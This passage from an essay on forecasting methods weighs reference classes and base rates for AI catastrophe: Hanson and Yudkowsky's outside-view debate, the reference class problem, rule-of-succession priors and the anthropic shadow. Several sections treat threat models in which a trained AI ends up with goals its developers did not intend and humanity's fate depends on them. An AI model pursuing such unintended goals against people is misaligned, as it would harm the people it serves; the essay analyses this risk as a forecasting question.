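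Sceptics often give just one example. In 2024 an argument spread online that the fear of AI is groundless because people once feared coffee would have terrible effects and it turned out to be harmless. A critic who nicknamed this the "coffeepocalypse" argument considered several interpretations, looking for one that would make it reasonable.

The first is that coffee shows a frightening prediction can be wrong. This is true, but it refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few people are. Those who are worried about AI make a similar argument in the other direction when they point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. That example also shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

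On another reading, the coffee example stands for all the panics that came to nothing, such as those about violent video games. That would be a proper outside view, but it requires comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real dangers that people ignored. The critic doubts that anyone has made this comparison or could make it.

Finally, the fear of coffee might be a sample of all past fears. How much we can learn from a sample depends on how it was chosen. Suppose that either 95% or 50% of alarms are false. A false alarm drawn at random favours the higher figure by 95 to 50, or about 2 to 1. But someone looking for a false alarm will find one in either case, so that example favours neither figure. The critic adds that the fear of coffee was not foolish, because kings worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did plan revolutions in them.

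The failed-prophecy class is most useful as evidence about forecasters' credibility. Someone who can't assess the technical arguments may reasonably give less weight to a forecaster whose earlier alarms were false, or to one who profits from causing alarm. But the class is weak evidence about the danger itself, because a real danger can follow any number of false alarms. According to AI Impacts, Hanson fears that public concern about AI before the problem becomes acute will lead people to dismiss it later, when they should be listening.

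### Species that lost out to a more intelligent one

People who expect AI to be dangerous often cite what happened to other animals once humans became more capable than they were. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest mammals, including mammoths, ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized relatives of the wombat. Many of these disappeared after people arrived. Humans hunted for food and burned vegetation for their own purposes, with no wish to exterminate the animals, which could neither stop them nor adapt quickly enough. The argument is that if AI becomes much more capable than people, people should expect their fate to depend on the AI's goals, as the fate of gorillas now depends on human goals.

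The same species displaced all the victims in this class, so the cases are far from independent, like the 8 billion human lives in the argument about within-lifetime learning. Researchers also still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed. The outcomes varied too. Africa kept more of its large mammals, perhaps because they had evolved alongside people. Dogs did well because they were useful and good company. Cattle and chickens have become extremely numerous, but they are not a comforting precedent because their numbers grew to supply people with food.

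Hanson draws milder lessons from the growth transitions he identifies. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he notes that humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming, but that these winners had a much less overwhelming advantage than our form of life had when it eliminated every trace of any other. He attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily. For example, a hunter could learn to farm, and a farming country could copy a steam engine.

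That is a good reason to expect rival AI developers to keep up with one another. It is less encouraging for people in general, since a person cannot copy an AI's abilities any more than a chimp could copy a human brain. But humans have one advantage that mammoths lacked, because they are building the AI and can try to choose its goals.

Hanson also thinks trade and shared institutions would protect people. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he points out that nobody fears a conspiracy of short people to murder tall ones, because the two groups trade with and marry one another, and he concludes that robots well integrated into the economy "would be unlikely to exterminate us". Mammoths had no such ties with people. But he also accepts that machines might become better than people at every job, which would push wages below what most people need to live. People would then have to live on income from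 property. Even a small share of a vastly larger economy could make them very comfortable, but only as long as the machines respected their ownership. Whether they would depends on the machines' goals, which the case of human evolution was supposed to help predict.

### Where the classes compete

Much of the disagreement over these classes disappears once it is clear what each one is evidence about. Suppose that developers build an AI with enough power to cause a catastrophe. The chance that it does so is roughly

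P(bad goals) × P(repair fails, given bad goals) × P(catastrophe, given both)

The evolution case bears on the first term, the record of cars and planes on the second, and the fate of the mammoths on the third. Imagine two people who both accept Yudkowsky's reading of human evolution and put the first term at 90%. Both also put the third at 80%. One trusts repair and gives it only a 5% chance of failing, while the other gives it a 75% chance:

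0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 3.6%

0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 54%

The estimates differ by a factor of 15 without disagreeing about evolution. Hanson's growth transitions affect the result indirectly, since an economy that doubles every month or two would leave engineers much less time for repairs. The failed prophecies are a reason to distrust the whole calculation, or the person who made it, rather than any one term, so they count against Yudkowsky's overall forecast and not his evidence about goals.

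These classes provide almost no evidence about what a trained system ends up wanting. Cars and economies have no goals, and nobody trained the humans who hunted mammoths to look after mammoths. The exception is the language models that Barnett and colleagues add to their list of repaired technologies, since those models are products of training. A sceptic who wants better evidence on this question than human evolution therefore has to look to language models, human learning or the breeding of dogs. Economic growth and failed prophecies are evidence about a different question, which may also be worth asking.

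| Reference class | Cases | What happened | Prediction for AI | Weakest point | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions: animal brains, humans, farming, industry | About four | Growth became roughly 60 to 250 times as fast | The economy doubles in weeks or months | Very few cases, with poor data on the older ones | Speed of change |
| Repaired technologies: cars, planes, electricity | Very many, never listed | Most of the familiar ones became much safer | Developers find faults and fix them | Repair needs failures that people notice and survive | Controllability |
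| Failed prophecies of doom or a new world | Very many, never counted | All failed, according to taw | The alarm is false | Nobody could have recorded a correct prophecy of extinction | Reliability of alarmed people |
| Displaced species: mammoths, ground sloths | Many victims, one displacer | Many died out, some survived, a few multiplied | People's fate depends on what AI wants | All the cases involve humans, and climate also played a part | Outcome of a gap in power |
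| Human evolution | One | People came to pursue goals other than genetic fitness | AI ends up with goals its developers did not intend | A single case, and an uncertain resemblance to AI training | What a trained system ends up wanting |

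## Is there a principled way to choose a reference class?

The reference classes people propose for AI lead to very different forecasts, so it matters whether there is a rule for choosing among them. Philosophers have looked for one since the nineteenth century. They have found rules that work well when there are many similar cases, but none that settles a forecast about a single new event.

### The reference class problem

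Any event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome usually differs from one class to another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate this with a rodeo that most spectators entered without paying. One spectator, Alfred, is a Canadian and a former boy scout. Nobody knows whether he paid, but three figures are available:

| Class that includes Alfred | Share who failed to pay |
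|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 99% |
| Canadians at the rodeo | 33% |
| Former boy scouts at the rodeo | 10% |

The chance that Alfred failed to pay is 99%, 33% or 10%, depending on which reference class we put him in. Describing him more fully doesn't help, because he is the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo, and a class of one provides no frequency until someone finds out whether he paid.

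This may look like a difficulty only for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises for all the main accounts of what probability is:

- **Frequency:** a probability is how often something happens within a class, so it changes with the class.
- **Classical:** a probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, the chance that the next side is at most half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are.
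- **Logical:** a probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence one includes.
- **Propensity:** a probability is the tendency of a certain kind of physical set-up to produce an outcome, and every set-up is of many kinds at once.
- **Subjective:** a probability is a person's degree of belief. If rational beliefs have to match known frequencies, the person must decide which frequencies to match.

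Some versions of these theories avoid the problem. A strict subjectivist, for example, can allow any degree of belief about Alfred, as long as a person's beliefs are consistent with one another. Hájek objects that such a theory no longer explains why anyone should rely on probabilities when making decisions. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor can call a patient's risk a degree of belief, but must still decide which facts should determine it.

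Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional on something. The chance that Alfred failed to pay is 33% given that he is Canadian and 10% given that he was a scout, and these statements don't conflict. Hájek accepts that this doesn't settle which figure to act on.

Choosing a reference class is much less of a problem for people who make many forecasts of the same kind. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict each patient's risk of needing to return. For one large group of patients, the first model gives an average risk of 20% and the second gives 40%. The hospital can treat that group as a new reference class and count how many patients come back. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, so the hospital can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this step improves the models and brings their predictions closer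 together. They estimate that about 34,000 cases could be enough to make two fairly good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. But the method doesn't resolve a disagreement about any one patient, and for AGI there are no outcomes to count.

### The weak inside view

In June 2008, Hanson presented his growth transitions as an outside view of AI. He warned that people often keep taking the inside view even after they learn that it works less well, partly to show off what they know. He thought they usually justify this by calling their own case exceptional, as people did when they said the old rules no longer applied to the dotcom economy, and he told readers to expect similar excuses about AI.

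The warning describes a real habit, but some cases are exceptional, and it gives no way to recognise them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, tried to provide one by matching methods to kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Example | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part behaves in a precisely known way | The path of the first moon rocket | Strong inside view | An exact prediction, even of something new |
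| Many past cases have similar causes, and planners tend to be too optimistic | Finishing an essay | Outside view | A spread of likely outcomes |
| The underlying causes have changed greatly | Self-improving AI | Weak inside view | A loose conclusion, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side |

His example of a weak inside view concerns Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. He saw no problem with extending this trend from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers had produced it and would still be doing the work. But if minds that ran a million times as fast replaced those engineers, he would expect progress to speed up, even if the trend had been steady for sixty years, though he would not try to say by how much.

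Hanson replied to these arguments several times. He said he had meant only that people neglect outside views and should give them as much attention as inside views, not that outside views always win. He agreed that comparisons become less useful as cases become less alike, but he saw no sharp point at which they become useless.

He also rejected Yudkowsky's contrast between surface resemblances and deep causes. He argued that all reasoning involves ignoring some features of a thing and concentrating on others, and that the right features depend on the question. A hammer's weight and size matter to someone who wants to know whether it is easy to carry, while its colour and texture matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration and might sensibly compare it to a mask. Hanson thought that the economics of growth had identified the right features for forecasting AI, because thousands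 of researchers had tested its concepts on other cases. Yudkowsky relied more on concepts he had worked out himself.

Yudkowsky answered that people know which features of a hammer matter because they can picture themselves carrying it. Hanson had listed mass and volume, but a thin pin ten feet long has little volume and would still be awkward to fit in a tool kit. Anyone who pictures this adds shape to the list. In the same way, a forecaster who puts farming, industry and AI in one class has already reasoned about what causes growth before taking the outside view.

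Yudkowsky is right that the choice of reference class depends on ideas about causes. But an idea that has predicted many other cases deserves more trust than one developed for the case in dispute, so Hanson is reasonable to demand concepts with a track record. This doesn't settle whether the track record of growth economics extends to machines that do the thinking.

### Reference class tennis

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky called disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own "reference class tennis". Hanson had offered growth transitions, and taw had offered failed prophecies. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would offer great changes in how optimisation works, a class with two earlier members: the origin of life and the arrival of human design. This class suggests that anyone who expects things to continue roughly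 as before will look far too cautious.

He didn't think his reference class settled anything either. If one AI suddenly raced ahead, people could say afterwards that AI had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they could say it had been like farming. If nothing happened, they could say it had been like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Any of these resemblances can seem obvious once the outcome is known.

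Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed in the comments about whether advanced aliens would be peaceful. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past contacts between civilisations. Yudkowsky replied that someone could just as well argue that those contacts became more peaceful as technology improved, and extend the trend to extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that people often search for a class that supports what they already believe.

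Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when the new case is like another ball from the same barrel. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished. A student's next essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as those are to each other, so the record is a good guide. In a later comment, Yudkowsky turned this into a test. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view.

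Someone replying to that comment questions whether the line is so sharp. Even a person who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to judge that this year is like the others, and could have used all their adult years instead. This is true, but the judgement is much easier for shopping than for AI. The test is still useful if treated as a matter of degree.

Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was trying to end the conversation, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do this, but thought he had done so in the 2008 warning by implying that anyone who disagreed was showing off. Hanson also said that views lie on a continuum from outside views, which rely on easily observed features, to inside views, which rely on more theoretical features and longer chains of inference. He proposed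 comparing how reliable and ambiguous each side's concepts were, and how well they had worked for other people.

Yudkowsky suggested instead that each side remove the labels, list the past events as bare facts, and see how much they imply about AI. He thought the step from farming to self-improving AI would then look weak. His own favourite case also looks weaker under this test. For a very long time, animals that left more copies of their genes became more common, and one of the resulting species now uses contraception. It doesn't obviously follow that a neural network will pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it to pursue. Drawing that conclusion requires an account of why the two cases should turn out alike.

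### Does human evolution pass Yudkowsky's test?

Yudkowsky's test compares two things, how far the new case is from the members of the class and how far they are from one another. A class with *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Hanson's four transitions make six pairs. A class with one member has

1 × 0 / 2 = 0

pairs, so there is nothing to compare the new case with. By his own test, then, human evolution does not provide an outside view of AI.

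Adding more cases doesn't solve this. Billions of human lives provide examples of learning from reward, but any two of them are far more alike than either is to the training of a neural network, so AI fails the test. A broader class might combine natural selection, dog breeding and human learning as processes that shape minds. These differ so much from one another that AI training may be no more of an outlier than the rest. But AI passes only because the class is so loose, and the results were acceptable in some of its cases and not in others.

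Yudkowsky's other standards also create trouble for his comparison between evolution and AI training. In 2008 he distrusted any pattern that people extend past a change in the causes that produced it. The human mismatch arose from a blind process that worked through a small genome, and AI training has neither feature. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* warned that a comparison between cases with so many differences may well fail to predict what happens. His critics could make the same objection to the comparison with evolution.

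He can reply that he never needed an outside view. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he writes that if he had seen how a hundred planets in roughly our position turned out, he would discuss those instead of relying on a weak inside view. With only one planet, he can use human evolution to illustrate and support a causal argument. He thinks the causes that matter are the ones natural selection and gradient descent share. Both select for results, and many different inner motives can produce the same results.

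As a weak inside view, the argument supports a modest conclusion. The claim that heavy training on a simple criterion doesn't guarantee a mind devoted to it is qualitative, and its support is strong and one-sided. The claim that the mismatch will appear late is more specific and has less support. A forecast that everyone will almost certainly die goes well beyond what he said in 2008 that the method could support, unless the further premises about power and repair have equally one-sided support.

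### What else people call an outside view

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, proposed that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had earlier encouraged the outside view after studying the research on superforecasters, generalists who have been unusually accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments. He objected to a remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI abilities), so any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs.

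He listed the things that he had heard people call an outside view. Besides forecasts from reference classes, they included:

- extending a trend line
- deferring to experts, markets or common opinion
- starting from a low prior probability, sometimes based only on intuition
- doubting a claim because it sounds weird or like science fiction
- shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- averaging the results of several methods.

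Kokotajlo listed the things people call an "outside view" and the things they call an "inside view", and one well-known model of when advanced AI might arrive appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. His main complaint was that the experiments supporting reference classes had given the other practices called an "outside view" an undeserved good reputation. For example, someone who rejects Yudkowsky's argument because extinction sounds like a film plot may feel supported by unrelated research on essay deadlines. Kokotajlo asked people to name the method they were actually using.

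A commenter defended the term "outside view", saying that in their experience people usually make clear which kind they mean. The commenter also argued that most of the practices on the list are alike in that they draw on how some class of cases usually turns out, without a causal model of the case at hand. For instance, someone might throw away a flyer about a secret cancer cure because most strange claims on flyers are false. The commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are always several.

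The same commenter also answered the complaint about tennis. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, every political question fitted many possible reference classes, yet good forecasters used classes successfully. People are often bad at causal reasoning about complicated social events, so even a mediocre class may improve their forecasts.

This shows that the choice of class is often manageable, at least for ordinary political questions. It gives much less support to a class chosen for AGI, and the commenter agreed that Tetlock's findings become less relevant as questions become less like his. Kokotajlo replied that he had nothing against reference classes and objected only to putting so many methods under one name. Yudkowsky doubted that changing the name would help, because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting".

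Even after choosing a reference class carefully, people can disagree about which cases belong in it. The commenter's example was the claim that AI had recently reached insect-level intelligence, which some people used to argue that human-level AI was near. The commenter was suspicious because researchers had said similar things before. Hans Moravec had compared the best machines of 1990 to insects, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly that level in the 1970s. Another participant replied that Bostrom may have meant only that the early programs were not very clever, in which case his remark doesn't belong in the class.

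Kokotajlo's proposed vocabulary includes "analogy" for a comparison that resembles a reference class but has fewer cases or looser similarities. The term accurately describes the argument from human evolution and most of the rival arguments about AI.

### Three rules for choosing a class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Life insurers do something like this when they group customers by age, sex and medical history. The rule doesn't help with Alfred, because the scouts and the Canadians are both narrower than the whole crowd, and neither group contains the other. For AI, the class of outer optimisers that produced a general intelligence has only one member, so the rule requires a broader class. We could drop the requirement of general intelligence, which would bring in dogs and other animals, or drop the requirement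 of an outer optimiser and include any powerful new technology, which would bring in cars and planes. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which of these broader classes to use.

Another rule is to choose the class by the features that cause the outcome. Roth and Tolbert describe an incident at a club in Washington, D.C., where a white woman ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the club, to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so she seems to have judged him by his race. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. Anyone who noticed this could tell that he wasn't an attendant, regardless of his race.

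This rule allows a reference class with only one case. If whatever caused the mismatch in humans is also present in AI training, human evolution is the right comparison. But one case isn't enough to identify that cause. The small genome, the lack of inspection and the selection for results were all present when the mismatch arose, and there is no second case in which one of them was missing. To separate their effects, researchers need other evidence, such as experiments that change one condition at a time.

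A third rule is to prefer classes that have yielded accurate predictions. A forecaster can test a class by setting aside one member and predicting it from the others. Hanson's series has three increases in the speed of growth, of about 150, 250 and 60 times. The 60 is based on industry's doubling time of 15 years, as observed by 2008, rather than his model's eventual 6.3 years. Someone who knew only the first increase would have predicted 150 for the second, and someone who knew the first two would have predicted their average, 200, for the third. The first prediction is within a factor of two, but the second is more than three times too high, so the series has a mixed record on only two tests. Human evolution can't be tested this way because it is the only member of its class, which leaves nothing to predict it from.

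Researchers might instead test the style of reasoning by looking at past disputes in which loose causal arguments conflicted with trends. Yudkowsky raised this idea in 2008 but couldn't think of a historical example. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion wanted someone to collect such disputes and record who had been right, and admitted that this would mean taking an outside view of which view to trust. The collector would also have to decide which past disputes were similar enough to the one about AI, and so would again have to choose a reference class.

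### Combining several classes

Many forecasters use several reference classes rather than choosing one. David Manheim, a superforecaster, argues for this approach in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), with examples such as how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small countries might be a better class. So might dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, though that description fits only Kim.

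Manheim argues that each reference class comes from a model of the world. A demographer, for example, thinks of life expectancy, and a political scientist thinks of how dictators fall. For AI, he expects a dozen researchers would propose at least a dozen classes. He advises consulting several models instead of relying on one.

The simplest way to combine classes is a weighted average. It can include a class with one member, but the weights then matter a great deal. Suppose that a forecaster applies the rule of succession to human evolution and gets a 67% chance of a serious mismatch, while some larger class suggests 10%. Giving human evolution a weight of 0.2 produces

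0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 10% ≈ 21%

and giving it a weight of 0.6 produces 44%. The single case doesn't determine which weight is right. Averaging also makes sense only for classes that are evidence about the same question, so Hanson's growth transitions, which concern speed, should not go into this calculation at all.

There is also no obvious list of classes to include. A commenter on Manheim's essay points out that *N* company shares can form 2^*N* different groups, even before considering different time periods. With 500 shares, that is about 3 × 10^150 possible classes. The few that come to mind reflect a forecaster's past experience, so the commenter recommends being less confident about any weights given to them.

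An average can also be badly wrong even when every class in it is relevant. With equal weights, Alfred's three classes give

(99% + 33% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 47%

But being Canadian and having been a scout might be separate signs that a spectator paid. The odds that a random spectator paid are 1 to 99. For scouts the odds are 9 to 1, which is 891 times as high, and for Canadians they are 2 to 1, which is 198 times as high. If the two signs are independent among those who paid and also among those who didn't, the odds for a Canadian former scout are

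(1 / 99) × 891 × 198 = 1,782

to 1 that he paid. The chance that Alfred failed to pay is then below 0.1%, whereas no weighted average of the three classes could go below 10%.

Manheim argues in the comments that averaging several models is better than using one, but worse than working out what can be learned from each. His example is Tesla's share price. Past prices were a poor guide in 2020 because the price had just risen far above them. A forecaster who models prices as moving at random needs to know how much they usually move, and can estimate this from the prices of options (the right to buy or sell shares at a set price). With a good model, the exact choice of reference class matters much less.

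For AI, a forecaster would need to know how much the evidence from different classes overlaps. Human evolution and human learning both seem to show that optimising a mind for something doesn't make the mind want that thing. But both cases involve the human brain, and some feature of that brain could explain both results. A forecaster who multiplied the odds, as in Alfred's case, would then count some evidence twice.

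## How can a base rate be set for something that has never happened?

Reference classes yield a useful frequency only if the outcome has occurred in at least one of them, however a forecaster combines them. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero in every class. Zero is clearly too confident a forecast, because unprecedented events do happen, but it is much harder to say which number should replace it.

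### What counts as a trial

The rule of succession, which turned one failure in one case into a forecast of 67%, can also handle a clean record. After *n* trials without an event, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

To find the chance that a technology will cause human extinction, a forecaster must first decide what a trial is:

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials to come | Forecast |
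|---|---|---|---|
| A year since industrialisation | 250 | 75 | 75 / 326 ≈ 23% |
| A year of human existence | 300,000 | 75 | 75 / 300,076 ≈ 0.025% |
| A powerful new technology | 20 | 1 | 1 / 22 ≈ 4.5% |

All three forecasts are based on the same fact, that no invention has killed everyone yet, but the highest is about 900 times the lowest. What a forecaster counts as a trial depends on where they think the danger comes from. Someone who counts all 300,000 years is treating the age of stone axes as evidence about the risk from engineered viruses. Someone who counts technologies has to decide which ones are powerful enough to include. Counting 200 harmless inventions instead of 20 lowers the forecast for the next one to 0.5%.

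Even the choice of trial length can change the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different assumptions. Before any data came in, Ada's method gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, and Byron's gave it 1/11.

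Sevilla and Erdil solve this problem by making the trials infinitely short. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance of an event in the next *t* years is then

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

Counting from industrialisation, 250 years ago, the formula still gives a 23% chance over the next 75 years. But the start date matters as much as before. Counting from the atomic bomb in 1945 gives 48%, and considering only a technology that is four years old gives 95%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula works badly in cases like the last one, where the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

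The rule of succession gives initial probabilities that are much too high. A forecaster who applied it year by year from 1776 would have begun with a 50% chance of extinction within one year and a 99% chance within a century. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* attributes this to the rule weighting all probabilities equally, even though many processes produce a given result only in rare edge cases.

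The rule also leaves no room for the event to be impossible. *A toy model for technological existential risk* treats each new technology as a ball drawn from an urn, where a black ball means extinction. One contributor to the discussion objects that there may be no black balls. Suppose that a forecaster gives this a 50% chance and otherwise follows the rule of succession. Twenty harmless draws are certain if the urn has no black balls, and have a chance of 1/21 if it may have some. The probability that it may have some therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/22, and the chance that the next ball is black is

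1/22 × 1/22 ≈ 0.2%

The forecast was 4.5% before the forecaster allowed for the urn having no black balls. We can't tell from the twenty harmless technologies whether 50% was the right chance to give that possibility.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to constrain these choices for another unprecedented event, the arrival of AGI. Working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he estimated the chance that AGI would arrive by 2036. He counted 64 years without success from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The rule of succession gave 16/81, or about 20%, for the next 16 years. But it also implied that the chance of building AGI within ten years had been 91% in 1956, or 99% if each trial was a month rather than a year.

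His method replaces the rule's hidden assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose:

- the start date, before which failures tell us little
- the trial, which might be a year or a given amount of research
- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the very first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the forecast, much as the sum of *a* and *b* did for Anna and Ben.

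If there is one virtual success and the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance of success in the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The rule of succession is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred an *N* of about 300, which gives 16/379, or roughly 4%, for AGI by 2036. He based this on four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability per year | How informative he found it |
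|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | From 1/3000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate | Most |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

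The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and accepted any value from 1/1000 to 1/100.

Davidson also tested other start dates. People have tried to automate their work since the first societies, so the count could start in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, the forecast for 2036 drops to about 0.2%. But ancient technology changed very slowly, so he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This weighting reduced almost 7,000 years to between 139 and 220 trials and raised the forecast to about 3%. The same correction would greatly shorten the 300,000-year record of human survival, since people invented very little in most of those years.

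The definition of a trial made more difference. When Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, his central forecast rose from 4% to 8%. When he used a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, it rose to 15%. Both quantities were growing fast, which meant many more trials would occur before 2036. After combining the definitions and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

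These figures are now of historical interest. The largest training run in his data was GPT-3's. He deliberately ignored all evidence about how close AI had come to the goal, because he wanted to know what a person could reasonably believe before looking at it.

The same formula can be applied to extinction. With a starting probability of 1/1000 for the first year, and 250 years without extinction since, the forecast for the next 75 years is 5.7%. With a starting probability of 1/10,000, it is 0.7%. After 300,000 years without extinction, both starting probabilities give about 0.025%. A short record therefore changes the forecast little, while a long one makes the starting probability nearly irrelevant but covers conditions unlike today's. Similarly, in Davidson's framework for AGI, decades without it were only weak evidence against its arriving soon, and anyone whose forecast for 2036 was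 below about 5% must have expected from the beginning that it would take centuries.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that AI research has no clear first trial, so the probability assigned to that trial is meaningless. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials are only a way to spread belief over how much time or effort AGI might take. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the forecaster still has to decide how to spread that belief. Davidson's method makes the decision visible and lets other people test how much it matters.

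### Reading a survivor's record

A record without human extinction is also the only kind anyone could have observed. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that observers therefore tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Writers on the subject call the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow", and some conclude that survival is little evidence of safety.

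Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this shadow biases estimates from the historical record. Rose (2024) shared the paper on a forum, where a commenter called trammell worked through the reasoning. Suppose that the yearly risk of a supervolcano that would kill everyone is either 50% or zero, and that both seem equally likely at first. After everyone survives a year, the chance that the risk is 50% becomes

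(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

Someone who moves to a place where the daily chance of rain is either 50% or zero would also lower their probability that it is 50% from 1/2 to 1/3 after one dry day. The traveller would have been alive to see the rain, but this doesn't change the update. In this example, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both give 1/3. Someone who takes the past frequency of zero as the probability will underestimate the risk, but they could make the same mistake about rain.

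Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the two assumptions give slightly different answers if there are several inhabited planets. Trammell attributed the difference to a separate argument about how many observers there will ever be, and Finnveden was largely persuaded. Scott Alexander, who had also been sceptical, concluded that the shadow might still hold if people define the relevant group of observers in an unusual way. The ordinary reading of a clean record seems sounder to me than the shadow, so failed prophecies of extinction are also slight evidence against a high risk.

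The problem is harder for the longer human record, because early humans could not have studied their own survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*μt*). With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 10%, and with a risk of 1 in 14,000 it is about one in a million. The paper concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year.

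Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then allowed for the time that people needed to become capable of science. In their simplest model, where this ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the correction never changes the limits by more than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that became scientific would have done so unusually quickly and would have short histories, so a long history is still evidence against a high risk. This reasoning fails if becoming capable of science always takes a fixed time, say 200,000 years, because every scientific species would then have survived at least that long, whatever the risk. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

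Their limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and not nuclear weapons or AI. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their limit.

For technological dangers, the 250 years since industrialisation are more relevant but much less informative. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 8%, so our survival is good evidence against a risk that high. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance is 78%, so our survival is little evidence against a risk that low. The risk may also have changed. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on deaths caused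 by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems that people fear.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, but they think extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past. The second is to use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

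A good track record might justify trusting someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can demonstrate skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, except that they never go below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. That figure assumes the two answer different questions, which lets luck obscure the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a chance below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble extinction from AI.

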